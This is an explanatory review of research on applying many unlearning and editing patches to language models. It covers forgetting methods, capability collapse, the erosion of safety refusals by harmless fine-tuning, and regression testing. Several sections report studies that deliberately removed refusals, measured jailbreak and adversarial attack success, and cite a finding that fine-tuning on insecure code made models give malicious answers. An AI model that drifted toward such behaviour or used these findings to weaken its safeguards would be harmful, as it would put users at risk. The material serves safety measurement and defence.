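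Their own method, COP, removes the part of the second update that lies along $a$:

$$b - (a\cdot b)\,a = (0,1) - 0.6\,(0.8,\,0.6) = (-0.48,\ 0.64).$$

This direction is at right angles to $a$, so the provider can move the weights along it without changing the output for $a$. The first deletion is therefore neither undone nor strengthened, as the formula for a sequence of patches requires. The patch is less efficient, however, because a full step in this direction lowers the output for $b$ by only 0.64. The provider needs a step about 1.6 times as long to get the same result.

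In a real model, COP stores the main directions of the signals that each forget set produces at every layer, then keeps later updates at right angles to all of them. The provider can then discard the forget set. In tests on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter model, five rounds of gradient ascent cut utility from 0.599 to 0.159 without COP and to 0.461 with it. COP helped less with NPO, where utility ended at 0.532 with COP and 0.496 without it.

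COP can run out of directions in which to change a layer. In the two-weight example, the first two requests use up both directions, so a third patch could not change the layer at all. Belieni and colleagues let each request reserve up to 256 directions per layer. A layer with 4,096 input dimensions, a common size in models with 8 billion weights, could therefore be full after 16 requests. The hypothetical provider's 13 patches would fit, but 489 separate ones would not. Reserving fewer directions per request leaves room for more patches but weakens the protection for earlier deletions.

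### Conflicting results for the same methods

A provider that wanted to choose between these methods would get little help from the published comparisons. O3 and ALKN do well in the papers that introduced them and much worse in some later tests:

| Method | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| O3 | Gao and colleagues: three TOFU requests, Llama 2 7B | Accuracy fell from 85% to 16% on forgotten questions, and from 86% to 85% on retained ones |
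| O3 | *FIT to Forget*: 300 requests, Llama 3 8B | Retain utility of 0.63 |
| O3 | Belieni and colleagues: five TOFU requests, Llama 3.2 3B | Utility fell only from 0.667 to 0.639, but the memorization score stayed high, at 0.91 compared with 0.99 before |
| O3 | Belieni and colleagues: five requests about real people, Llama 3.2 3B | Utility fell from 0.497 to 0.062 |
| ALKN | Wuerkaixi and colleagues: five TOFU requests, Phi-1.5 | Utility fell from 0.524 to 0.453 |
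| ALKN | *FIT to Forget*: 300 requests, Llama 3 8B | Retain utility of 0.62 |
| ALKN | Belieni and colleagues: five TOFU requests, Llama 3.2 3B | Utility fell from 0.667 to 0.040 |

Some of this spread comes from different models and different measures of utility. Some may also come from how carefully each team tuned its rivals' methods, although Belieni and colleagues say they tuned every method for the best trade-off. O3's results depend heavily on its detector. If the detector misses a question about deleted material, the original model answers it, and if it flags too many ordinary questions, the adapter makes the answers worse. COP has had no such outside test, and its evidence comes from one run per setting with five requests.

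### Ten thousand edits

Researchers have tested model editing on a much larger scale than unlearning, but they usually make 100 edits at a time. At that rate, 10,000 edits change the weights only 100 times, fewer than in the longest unlearning test. An engineer editing a model can also stop once it gives the intended new answer, whereas gradient ascent has no natural stopping point.

Older editing methods still ruin a model eventually. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, trace part of the damage to the norm of the edited weight matrices, a measure of their overall size. If an edit adds $\Delta$ to a matrix $W$, then

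$$\|W+\Delta\|^2 = \|W\|^2 + 2\langle W,\Delta\rangle + \|\Delta\|^2.$$

The middle term is positive if the edit points the same way as the existing weights and negative if it points the opposite way. Even if this term averages out to zero, every edit adds $\|\Delta\|^2$ to the squared norm. A hundred unrelated updates, each a tenth the size of the original matrix, would increase the norm by 41%. Gupta and colleagues applied 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, a widely used method, and the norms of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold. MEMIT's updates must therefore have been much larger than those in this example, or have kept pointing in the same direction.

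A language model adds the outputs of its layers together, so as the norms of the edited layers grow, those layers supply more of the total signal. Before editing, layer 8 supplied about 1% of it. After the MEMIT edits, layer 8 supplied almost 40%, and the five edited layers together supplied 85%. The edited layers then override what the other layers contribute, which helps the edits succeed but ruins performance on tasks that depend on the other layers.

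The team's remedy, ENCORE, stops optimizing for each new fact once it is the model's most likely answer, instead of driving its probability towards 100%. It also adds a penalty, $\lambda_n\|\hat W - W_0\|^2$, that grows as the edited matrix $\hat W$ moves away from the original $W_0$. With ENCORE, Llama 3 8B went through 10,000 edits with no noticeable loss on six standard tasks. About 89% of the edits succeeded, compared with 50% for MEMIT.

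Damage also depends on which parts of a matrix the edits disturb. Any matrix is a sum of channels, each of which responds to one input direction, scales it by a number called a singular value, and sends it out in one output direction. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt matrices in Llama 3 8B from only the dominant channels, those with the largest singular values, keeping just enough to make up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model kept about 63% of its performance on a set of language tasks. Adding random noise to the dominant channels did serious harm, while adding the same amount to the weakest ones did almost none.

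The team then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds. Performance held steady for about ten rounds and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. By then, some dominant directions were nearly at right angles to their original orientation. A provider that tested the model after five rounds and extrapolated would have expected performance to stay steady. The team's broader measure of drift dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling, so it too would have given a late warning.

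REVIVE, the safeguard Zhang and colleagues built, breaks each update down by channel and removes the parts that affect the dominant ones. After 10,000 edits, protected models kept about 86% of their performance on the language tasks, whereas models edited with plain MEMIT had collapsed by 3,000. REVIVE still greatly improved the success of the edits at 20,000, but the main results on general ability stop at 10,000.

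Neither method changed only the facts it was meant to edit. Both teams tested neighbouring facts, which should have stayed the same. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B scored about 90% on this check before editing and 62% after 10,000 edits with MEMIT and REVIVE. Gupta and colleagues report 60% with ENCORE. A provider could therefore see steady scores on standard tasks while the model gave more wrong answers about subjects close to the corrected ones.

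### Whether early edits help or harm later ones

Under some methods, early edits make later ones more successful. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a sequence of 20,000 edits and found that the last 10,000 worked better when they followed the first 10,000 than when they were applied alone.

The methods with this property all use what Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalization. For each edit, the method calculates a gradient $v$, which indicates how a layer's output should change. It then subtracts the average $m$ of all gradients so far and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

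$$\tilde v = \frac{v - m}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting the average removes whatever the edits have in common. Suppose each of 100 edits moves the weights one unit in a shared direction and one unit in a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. The shared parts add up to 100 units, but the individual parts add up to only $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Removing the shared part therefore prevents most of the drift. The method needs enough edits to estimate the average accurately, so early edits improve the treatment of later ones.

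Ma and colleagues prove that this process keeps updates bounded and, for unrelated edits, nearly at right angles to one another. The proof assumes that edits keep coming from the same distribution and that the gradients drift less and less. A provider that deals with addresses one month and a weapons hazard the next may not meet the first condition. Replacing the warm-up edits with medical ones made little difference, but the target edits stayed the same in kind throughout.

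Their improved version, StableEdit, remained effective over sequences of up to two million edits, and scores on general language tasks stayed close to the original model's through 30,000 edits. When they removed normalization from StableEdit, its success rate on Mistral 7B fell from 79% to 39%. The unedited model also scored 39%, so the edits had failed to take effect in this test, although they describe the drop as a collapse.

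Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that editing weights has deeper limits. Their argument concerns the signals inside the model, which are strong in some directions and extremely weak in others. Let $s_k$ be the usual size of the signal in direction $k$, and $c_k$ the change that an edit causes there. The relative distortion is

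$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{s_k}.$$

A change of 0.1 distorts a signal of size 10 by 1%, but it is ten times as large as a signal of size 0.01. In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers list, the strongest direction was more than four million times as strong as the weakest. They found that even a single edit often changed many directions by more than the original signal, and they argue that these distortions spread through later layers and accumulate over a sequence.

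This doesn't necessarily contradict REVIVE, which deliberately steers edits into weak channels, because Zhang and colleagues measured the strength of channels in the weights, while Ren, Song and colleagues measured the strength of signals passing through the model. Ren, Song and colleagues also say that their formula concerns fragility and doesn't assume that the weak directions mean anything. A tenfold distortion may be harmless if the model hardly uses that direction.

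The choice of tests explains some of the remaining disagreement. The more optimistic studies judge general ability mostly by short language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Ren, Song and colleagues also test mathematical reasoning and whether a model can draw conclusions from an edited fact. They report that editing weights consistently damaged core abilities, and that a simple retrieval system, which looked up the new facts in a document store, did better in every condition. This is a good reason to use retrieval for corrections and news, but not for requests to erase information from the weights.

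### From small models to commercial ones

The models in these experiments had at most 14 billion weights, and most had 8 billion or fewer. *FIT to Forget* leaves models of 70 billion weights or more to future work. Larger models might have more room to absorb changes, but the evidence is mixed. After 60 rounds of gradient ascent, Qwen3 14B still had a retain utility of 0.68, while Llama 3 8B was at zero. Qwen also reached zero by round 180. These models come from different families, so size may not be the reason for the difference. Within one family, Belieni and colleagues found the opposite with plain NPO. Five patches left the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 with 83% of its utility and the three-billion-weight version with 68%.

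Results also transfer poorly between models of similar size. After 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Ma and colleagues measured success rates of 86% on Llama 3 8B, 50% on GPT-J 6B and zero on Mistral 7B. A commercial developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on a public model will be safe on its own.

The requests in these studies are simpler than real ones. TOFU's fictional authors appear only in a few thousand questions that researchers recently trained the model on, while the model may have learned a real person's details from many documents and formats. The experiments also tend to repeat one kind of change. A provider would apply unlearning, edits and general fine-tuning to the same weights, and any of these could undo or amplify the others.

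Finally, the standard benchmarks may not represent what customers use a commercial model for. After 300 requests with FIT, Qwen3 14B had lost less than one point on MMLU but more than ten on grade-school mathematics. Performance on long tasks could fall even more, because errors compound over many steps. If an agent needs 50 correct steps in a row to finish a programming job, and patches lower its success rate per step from 99.5% to 99%, its chance of finishing falls from 78% to 61%. A benchmark of single steps would show a drop of only half a point.

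## Whether repeated patching weakens safe behaviour

A long series of patches could also weaken a model's refusals in two ways. Harmless training might erode them with each update, and the losses might add up. A patch on one subject might also change the model's behaviour on others. Many experiments have found that harmless training erodes refusals. Far fewer have tested whether the losses add up or whether they spread to other subjects, and those described here did not use ordinary deletion patches.

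### Harmless training and refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned language models that had already had safety training. Ten harmful examples were enough to compromise that training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, with nothing harmful in them, made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Newer models have the same weakness. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four small models on harmless data from up to five subjects, with one pass through each dataset. They measured each model's average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests before and after. It fell in 15 of the 16 cases:

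| Model | Refusal rate before | Change after mathematics | Programming | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 points | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The subject of the training data doesn't by itself predict how far a model's refusal rate will fall. Training on programming data cut Llama 3.2 3B's rate from 78% to 14% but left Qwen3 4B's almost unchanged. Each figure comes from a single run, and Seth and colleagues were demonstrating their own repair software, but most of the drops are too large to dismiss as noise.

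The choice of test matters too. After its medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 80% of the requests in one widely used set, HarmBench, and 22% of those in another, AdvBench. In a separate case, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial questions about lending, however, the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 67% to 96%. (All the percentages they give for the lending test are multiples of one twenty-fourth, so it may have had only 24 questions.)

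One explanation is that safety training uses far less data than the training before it, so any further training tends to pull the model back towards its earlier habits. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the examples that pull hardest. They selected 3,000 examples from a harmless instruction set of 15,000 by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example pushes on the weights.

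Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 2.1% of harmful requests before this training. The rate rose to 5.8% after training on examples with mid-sized gradients, 12.7% after training on randomly selected examples and 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients. The most damaging examples stood out for their short answers, about 11 tokens on average, rather than for their subject matter. These clashed with the model's tendency to answer at length. Training on them also left the model's predictions closer to those of the version without safety training.

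### Losses over a sequence of updates

If every harmless update pulls a model back towards the same earlier state, the losses in safety should add up. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this by training adapters for Llama 2 7B Chat on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples per subject. Their safety score, out of 100, averages tests of how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthfully it answers and how free its answers are of social bias.

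| Training method | Start | After medicine | Law | Programming | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad, which removes the parts of an update that conflict with safety training | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

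After updates on three subjects, the unprotected model had lost more than half its safety score but only 1.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Over the same three subjects, Mistral 7B's safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2, while its MMLU score fell by 1.4 points. A provider that tested only general knowledge would have approved all of these updates.

The losses also grew at first. The first three updates removed 14%, 21% and 29% of the remaining score, and the next two removed about a quarter each. If every update had removed the same share as the first, the model would have finished at 42 instead of 25. Guo and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to the fact that even a badly damaged model still refuses some requests. The order of the first three subjects made little difference. The unprotected model scored between 40.5 and 44.9 after those three updates in all six possible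 orders.

The scores look oddly high. To average 91.4, Llama 2 must have scored at least 74% for truthfulness, even if it was perfect on the other two tests. Bach and colleagues report about 40% on the same truthfulness benchmark for newer models they had fine-tuned. Researchers score this benchmark in several ways, so both figures may be right, but the downward trend is more reliable than the scores themselves.

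SafeAnchor protects refusals in much the same way as COP, the unlearning method that keeps each update at right angles to earlier deletions. It runs 500 example requests, some harmful and some harmless, through the model and finds the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for answering them safely. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect. The basic method removes the part of each update that lies along these directions, and the full version relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety. After training on each subject, it also tests the model on 200 harmful requests and gives it a short round of safety training if the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original. This was needed in only 3 of 15 updates. After three subjects, the protected model scored 61.4 on those subjects, compared with 62.7 without protection.

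Even with SafeAnchor, the model lost about two points per subject, with no sign of levelling off. At that rate, 13 updates would lower its score to about 66. The hypothetical provider's patches would use far less data than 5,000 examples, so this figure is not a forecast for its model.

Bach and colleagues also ran a sequence of harmless updates: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They report the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers as an average over the four stages:

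| Model | Before | All examples | A random fifth | The fifth with middling gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | – | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Most general-ability scores differed by no more than a point or two between methods. Choosing examples by gradient clearly helped, though the random selections show that some of the improvement came from training on less data. These averages confirm that models can be much less safe during a series of harmless updates. They can't show whether each update reduced safety, and the rates varied so much between stages that some updates may have increased it.

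Damage may also build up before refusal tests detect it. Peng and colleagues (2024) found that random changes to a model's weights hardly affect its safety until they pass a certain size, when safety collapses. Building on this work, Bach and colleagues measured a model's safety margin, meaning how much safety it retained under such changes. After Qwen 2.5 was trained on the examples with middling gradients, its rate of harmful answers was still only 5.8%, but its safety margin had shrunk by a sixth. A series of patches could therefore use up the margin while the model kept passing its tests. Guo and colleagues saw a steady decline rather than a sudden collapse, though they measured safety only once per subject.

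### Spillover from one subject to another

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a similar effect from unlearning. They deliberately removed refusals on one subject, either cybersecurity or general safety, and measured refusals on that subject and six others. The scores run from 0 to 100:

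| Subject of the requests | Mistral 7B before | Cybersecurity refusals removed | General safety refusals removed | Qwen 2.5 7B before | Cybersecurity refusals removed | General safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| General safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
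| Medical and legal advice | 46 | 40 | 17 | 42 | 42 | 33 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 23 | 24 | 17 | 35 | 25 | 7 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had limited effects elsewhere, apart from a 30-point drop in Mistral's general safety refusals. Removing general safety refusals affected almost everything. In Mistral, it cut cybersecurity refusals by 85%, more than the 61% cut in the general safety refusals it targeted.

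MMLU scores fell by about a point at most, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues kept only versions whose general knowledge had stayed nearly level. That selection is close to what a commercial provider would do if it approved patches using ordinary benchmarks.

The spillover in Mistral followed similarities in how the model represented different subjects. In one early layer, general safety requests produced activations similar to those for every other subject, while activations for cybersecurity requests mainly resembled those for general safety. If this pattern holds more widely, a provider could predict which refusals a patch might weaken before applying it, but two interventions are too few to establish that.

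These experiments removed refusals on purpose, so they do not measure the effect of ordinary deletion requests, such as a patch that hides Anna Berg's address. They are more relevant to a provider that deliberately loosens its rules, as Anthropic did when it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Making that kind of change by altering a model's weights could also weaken its refusals on other subjects. The tests counted only refusals, so they do not show that the models became malicious in the way Betley and colleagues described.

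### Safeguards in image generators

Developers often use unlearning itself as the safeguard that stops an image generator from producing nudity or violence. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) applied 11 unlearning methods to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each protected model on about 5,000 harmless captioned photographs. A standard measure of image quality improved in every case, so a provider that checked only image quality would have considered the update a success.

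The benchmark turns the change in harmful output, $\Delta h$, into a robustness score:

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}}.$$

A score of 0.5 means no change, and a lower score means the model became more harmful. On the main set of harmful prompts, four of the 11 methods scored below 0.5. After fine-tuning on captions in other languages, six averaged below 0.5. On jailbreak prompts, six of the models trained on ordinary photographs scored below 0.5, including three that had looked stable on the main set. One of those three, ESD, fell from 0.68 on the main set to 0.02 on the jailbreak prompts.

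The size of the damage is unclear because the published scores don't fit this formula. One method, SalUn, scored 0.726, which would mean that $\Delta h$ was about −1. If $\Delta h$ is in percentage points, SalUn's harmful output would have had to fall by a full point, but it apparently started at only 0.2%. If $\Delta h$ is a fraction between −1 and 1, $R$ can only lie between 0.27 and 0.73, yet the scores on the main set run from 0.15 to 0.98. The results may still show which methods held up best. Alam and colleagues tested only a single update in each case, so their results provide no evidence about the effect of repeated updates.

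### Why new releases cannot settle the question

Commercial models change often, so comparing old and new versions might reveal cumulative damage. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of which combined text with an image, to four models and later to their successors. Human raters judged how harmful each answer was, and an attack counted as a success if it produced harmful content.

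| Family | Older model | Attack success | Newer model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Pixtral | Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |
| Qwen | Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives different ones for some of the older models. For GPT-4o on text-only prompts, for example, the main text gives 4% and the appendix gives 30%. With the main text's figures, GPT and Claude still get worse and Pixtral still improves, but Qwen's improvement disappears. The two rounds also had different raters. Stricter raters in the second round could have raised all four rates, but that would not explain why some rose while others fell.

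The comparison is good evidence that a newer model isn't necessarily safer, but it provides very little evidence about patches, because a new release can differ from its predecessor in architecture, training data, safety training and filters all at once. Ford and colleagues had access only to the models' public interfaces and acknowledge that they cannot attribute the differences to any particular cause. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often, which may reflect a deliberate decision to answer more borderline questions.

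Suppose a year of patches had raised GPT-4o's rate from 19% to 30%, and the new training for GPT-5 had then lowered it to 27%. The published comparison would look the same if the patches had left the rate at 19% and the new training had raised it by eight points. To tell which had happened, researchers would have to start from one set of weights and vary only the patches.

### Repeating the safety training

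A developer could respond to this evidence by repeating safety training after each update, and some repairs do work well. After programming training lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 78% to 14%, Seth and colleagues raised it to 68% by adding weight changes from separate safety training, a repair that took seconds. Repeating the programming training with a built-in safeguard gave 89%, and unlearning harmful material gave 99%. These last two rates are higher than the original, which may mean that the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests. The average refusal rate can't show whether the safeguards improved or the model became too cautious.

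Repairs can also miss damage that the developer didn't measure. The repaired credit-risk assistant refused 93.5% of general harmful requests, slightly more than before its training on loans. But 92% of its answers to the lending questions still cited protected attributes, compared with 67% originally. Mushtaq and colleagues added examples of proper refusals on the affected subjects to the training, with mixed results. Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity recovered fully, but its bias score rose only from 39.5 to 56.5, compared with 96.5 originally. In Guo and colleagues' sequence, mixing safety examples into every update slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

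Safety training is also a revision, and it could undo earlier deletions. When Li and colleagues trained models on general instructions, some facts the models had unlearned came back. The hypothetical provider would therefore have to repeat its deletion checks after each round of safety training and repair any deletion that had failed. Those repairs might weaken the refusals again.

The provider could also avoid stacking patches by returning to the January weights each month and applying all the year's requests so far in a single patch. The model would then never be more than one update away from its last safety training. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes a model-editing algorithm that gives the same result after each edit as making all the edits so far in one batch. In its tests, batch editing remained effective after 10,000 edits, while two common sequential methods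 failed after 2,000. The tests covered only the success of the edits and general language ability, so they don't show whether a large batch weakens refusals less than sequential edits do. To rebuild a deletion patch each month, the provider would also have to keep the deleted material or some substitute for it.

### The missing measurement

A search of research preprints in December 2026 found no study that measured refusals after a long series of real deletion or takedown requests. The longest unlearning test described so far, with 300 requests, measured forgetting and ordinary abilities. The criteria for continual unlearning in *ICCU* cover forgetting, general ability and the order of unlearning requests, but not whether the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Ren and colleagues list sequential requests among the practical problems that still limit unlearning.

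*Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the refusal rate after unlearning as the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. Researchers could easily measure the effect of repeated patching by calculating this rate after every patch in a long series instead of after a single one.

The nearest evidence on long sequences of edits concerns how well a model judges what it reads. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 sequential edits to Qwen 2.5 7B. Before and after the edits, Anand gave the model passages that contradicted facts it had learned and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to the one in the passage. In the most cautious version of the experiment, the edits left the MMLU score unchanged to four decimal places. But on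 facts that Anand had not edited, the model's preferences varied 36% less from case to case, so it was worse at judging which passages to believe. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which of its answers were right. A random change of the same size to the weights had almost no such effect, so the damage came from the edits themselves. Long sequences can therefore cause harm that standard tests miss, though this result doesn't show that they weaken refusals.

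Deletion patches might weaken safe behaviour less than the updates in these studies. They use much less data, and a patch that teaches a model to say "I don't know" could make it refuse more often, including when it should answer. Unrelated patches might also partly cancel out, whereas harmless fine-tuning seems to pull models back in a common direction. But deletion methods such as gradient ascent can change the weights drastically, and a provider with hundreds of requests would apply many more patches than the five updates Guo and colleagues applied.

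A direct test would start with three copies of the same safety-trained model. Researchers would apply several hundred deletion patches to one, give another the same amount of unrelated harmless training, and leave the third alone. After every patch, they would give all three the same harmful and harmless prompts. University researchers could do this on a small open model with invented deletion requests. Testing a commercial model with real deletion requests would need the cooperation of the company that receives them.

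## How to test each revision for hidden damage

Suppose the provider has finished its August patch, which covers 40 deletion requests, including Anna Berg's. Before releasing it, the provider has to test whether the model meets the new requests and still meets all earlier demands. It also has to test the model's ordinary abilities, its safety behaviour, and its answers to questions that the developers didn't use to tune the patch.

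### New and earlier demands

Testers start with the August requests. They ask for Anna Berg's address in many wordings and languages, try known jailbreaks, and ask who lives at 12 Mill Lane. They also ask about her job and about other people with her name, to see whether the patch removed too much. They should test the version that users will receive, after any rounding of the weights. To check a claim about the weights themselves, they repeat the questions with the filters off.

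They then rerun the tests for January to July, because later patches can bring deleted material back. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes erasing knowledge about the Eiffel Tower from a language model with half a billion weights. The erasure cut the probability of the original answer from about 95% to about 1 in 7,400. After two more edits on other subjects, that probability rose to about 1 in 130, still far below its original level, but the deletion had weakened since the researchers checked it.

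*Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) reports the same problem in image generators. Over 300 deletions, images that had passed the deletion test later returned. Those that returned within the next 30 deletions had tended to be easier to recover right after they were deleted. A provider could measure how easily each image can be recovered at that point to decide which old deletions to check most often.

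Each check of an old deletion takes many answers. If each release adds $r$ requests and each request needs $q$ test answers, release $k$ needs $rqk$ answers, and all releases up to that point need

$$rq\,\frac{k(k+1)}{2}.$$

With 40 requests a month and 60 answers per request (20 questions, each asked three times), the January release needs 2,400 answers and the December release needs 28,800. The total is 187,200 for the first year and 532,800 for the second. A company that serves millions of users can generate that many answers, but it also has to grade them.

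*CASPER* (2026) proposes limiting the burden of testing by grouping related tests and choosing which groups to run first after a change. This suits early drafts of a patch, but if a test is still skipped before release, nobody has confirmed that an earlier deletion still holds.

### Ordinary abilities

A model's average score can rise after an update while some of its answers get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines six model updates on six benchmarks and finds no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, that reliably predicts which answers will get worse. Testers therefore can't rely on rechecking only the answers the new version seems unsure about.

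*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies building products on someone else's model set a separate pass mark for each kind of task, so that a gain in one doesn't hide a loss in another. A programming assistant might have to pass 95% of its tests on database code, format every structured output correctly and produce no security violations. In a small trial with 25 prompts, Claude models' database and login code stayed stable from one version to the next, while their structured outputs often changed. The researchers chose the pass marks by intuition and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to set them properly or how many repeated runs are enough.

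Separate pass marks don't help if the tests omit the affected task. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep messages short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it. Anthropic has since promised to run broad tests on every change to the system prompt, measure the effect of each line, and release riskier changes gradually.

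### Counting changed decisions

Testers can also compare what two versions do with each request. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for this purpose. Let $g_t(x)$ be the outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. The drift between consecutive versions is the probability that they choose different outcomes for a request drawn from the service's normal traffic:

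$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right].$$

Suppose that, out of 1,000 test requests, the August version answers 30 that the July version refused, and refuses 30 that the July version answered. The overall refusal rate hasn't changed, but $D$, the share of requests that the two versions handle differently, is 6%, and engineers have 60 specific requests to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements, but $D$ doesn't distinguish them from damage.

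$D$ also does not measure changes in the content of an answer. If the July version gave the correct dose of a medicine and the August version gives a dangerous one, the request adds nothing to $D$ because both versions answered. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness separately.

Randomness complicates the comparison, because a model that refuses a borderline request half the time will often respond differently when the test is repeated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the same version gave a different result on 2.8% of repeated questions for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4. A provider should therefore run the July version twice and use the disagreement between the two runs as the threshold that $D$ must exceed.

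### How many answers a test needs

Serious failures are rare, so a small test can easily miss an increase. Suppose 0.4% of the July version's answers are bad and the patch raises this to 0.9%. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real change. The number of answers they need from each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

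where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With $p_1 = 0.004$ and $p_2 = 0.009$, this gives about 4,050. On average the July answers would then include 16 bad ones and the August answers 36. With 500 answers from each, the averages would be 2 and 4.5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if testers ask the same question in several wordings. In Kaplan's data, such repetition up to tripled the variance of a comparison, which would raise the requirement to about 12,000 answers. Asking eight questions hundreds of times each doesn't solve the problem, because the result still depends on which eight questions the testers chose.

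Testing many behaviours at once creates false alarms. If a provider tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level, a harmless patch has a

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

chance of failing at least one. Testing each category at 0.25% brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but the comparison of 0.4% with 0.9% then needs about 7,700 answers from each version.

### Comparing with more than the previous version

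Suppose a model gives good answers to 90% of a set of difficult questions, and each of 50 patches lowers this by 0.1 percentage points, so the final version scores 85%. To detect the drop from the first patch, from 90% to 89.9%, testers would need about 1.4 million answers from each version. To detect the full drop by comparing the first and last versions, they would need only about 680 from each. Without that comparison, a provider could approve all 50 patches and never notice the decline.

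Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a similar decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep. They scored the software on the share of ill patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two, so every pair of updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to 5 points in one score if the other improved. When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both scores ended well below their starting values.

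Comparing each version with a fixed baseline prevents this decline but isn't enough by itself. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A rule that compared them only with the original performed about as badly as approving everything, because a version could lose most of the earlier improvement and still match the original.

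The safer rules that Feng and colleagues designed compare each candidate with every version approved before it, starting with the oldest. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals over a series of updates. In the simulation with alternating versions, however, comparing only with the last approved version gave the best average performance. A provider with many versions could approximate the safer rules by comparing each candidate with the previous version, the January version and the best version so far on each measure.

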